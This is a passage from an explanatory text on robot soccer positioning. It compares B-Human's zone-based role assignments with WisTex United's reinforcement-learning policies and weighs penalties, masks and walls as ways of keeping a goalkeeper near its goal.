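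Each robot then looks for the best position in its cell, using a rating that depends on its role. For example, a defender's rating is higher between the ball and its own goal. All the ratings decrease near the edge of the cell, which works like a zone penalty in a hand-written program.

One robot at a time normally leaves its position to play the ball. The program chooses the robot that should reach the ball soonest, but adds to the goalkeeper's estimated time when the ball is far from its goal, so the goalkeeper can come out for a nearby ball but rarely runs upfield. The chosen robot keeps its place in the tactic while it is away, so the others don't shift to replace it. Staying in position spaces the players out and makes passing more useful.

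The method depends on knowing where every robot is. The robots estimate their own positions to within about 10 centimetres, according to an informal check, and exchange messages about the ball. If their information differs, two robots may both chase the ball. The researchers tuned the program to risk this rather than have no robot go.

More elaborate cells could account for the players' movement. *Agent Utilities over Generalized Voronoi Regions and their Gradients* (Costa, Ögren and Ribeiro, 2026) assigns each point to the player that can reach it at the lowest cost, given each player's speed, direction and physical ability, so a stronger defender gets a larger region.

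B-Human's record shows that assigned positions can work very well, but not that they work better than learned ones. Hasselbring and colleagues credit both the existing team software and the new learned walking and kicking skills. They don't report any matches in which a learned program replaced the positioning program.

In *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024) left more of the decisions to learning. They took walking, vision and localisation from an earlier version of B-Human's software and trained four policies to make higher-level decisions. Their team, WisTex United, won the 2024 Challenge Shield, a five-a-side division of RoboCup. It won seven of its eight games and outscored its opponents 39–7.

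The robot switches between these policies according to fixed rules. If a teammate is closer to the ball, the robot uses a positioning policy. Near the opponents' goal, it uses one trained to make small, precise movements. If an opponent is within half a metre of the ball, it uses a policy for contested balls. Otherwise, it uses one that chooses the direction of a kick.

The positioning policy earned a positional reward for moving towards a location that the designers had chosen. This reward isn't weighed against the reward for moving the ball forward, because a separate policy learns from each. A goalkeeper could be built the same way, with one policy for guarding the goal and another for playing the ball. The designer would then have to write a rule for switching between them, instead of choosing a penalty large enough to keep the goalkeeper from chasing the ball.

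Labiosa and colleagues tested how much separate skills mattered by having a real robot attack against a weakened defender and goalkeeper. With all its skills, the robot scored in 6 of 10 attempts. It scored 3 times without the policy for contested balls, 4 times without the one for the goal area, and never without the kicking policy. With so few attempts, only the drop to zero is convincing. They didn't remove the positioning policy, so the test doesn't show how much the assigned positions contributed.

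Fixed rules are also easy to change. During the competition, the team noticed that the policy for the goal area worked well, so they enlarged the region where robots used it. A similar change to a single learned policy might have required retraining.

### The case for keeping the penalty

A penalty is the easiest of these methods to apply when the designer can't predict how the agent will move. It requires only a trivial check of whether the agent is outside its zone, whereas a mask or shield requires predicting whether an action will take the agent outside. That prediction may be difficult in a simulated match with shoves, slips and rebounds.

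Penalties also suit a line that an agent should sometimes cross, because the agent can learn when leaving is worthwhile. With a mask, the designer has to think of each exception, such as letting the goalkeeper leave when it is closest to the ball. B-Human's program does something similar by comparing arrival times. But an agent trained with a penalty may misjudge when to cross, so penalties are unsuitable where a single crossing could injure someone.

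A designer can also combine a penalty with a wall. A penalty of 0.01 per step prevents most of the goalkeeper's long runs upfield, but it also deters some useful dashes for a loose ball. If a wall 15 metres beyond the box makes long runs impossible, the designer can lower the penalty to 0.001, so that a dash is worthwhile for a tenth of the gain. The goalkeeper might still spend too long between the box and the wall, so the smaller penalty must be large enough to bring it back to the box.
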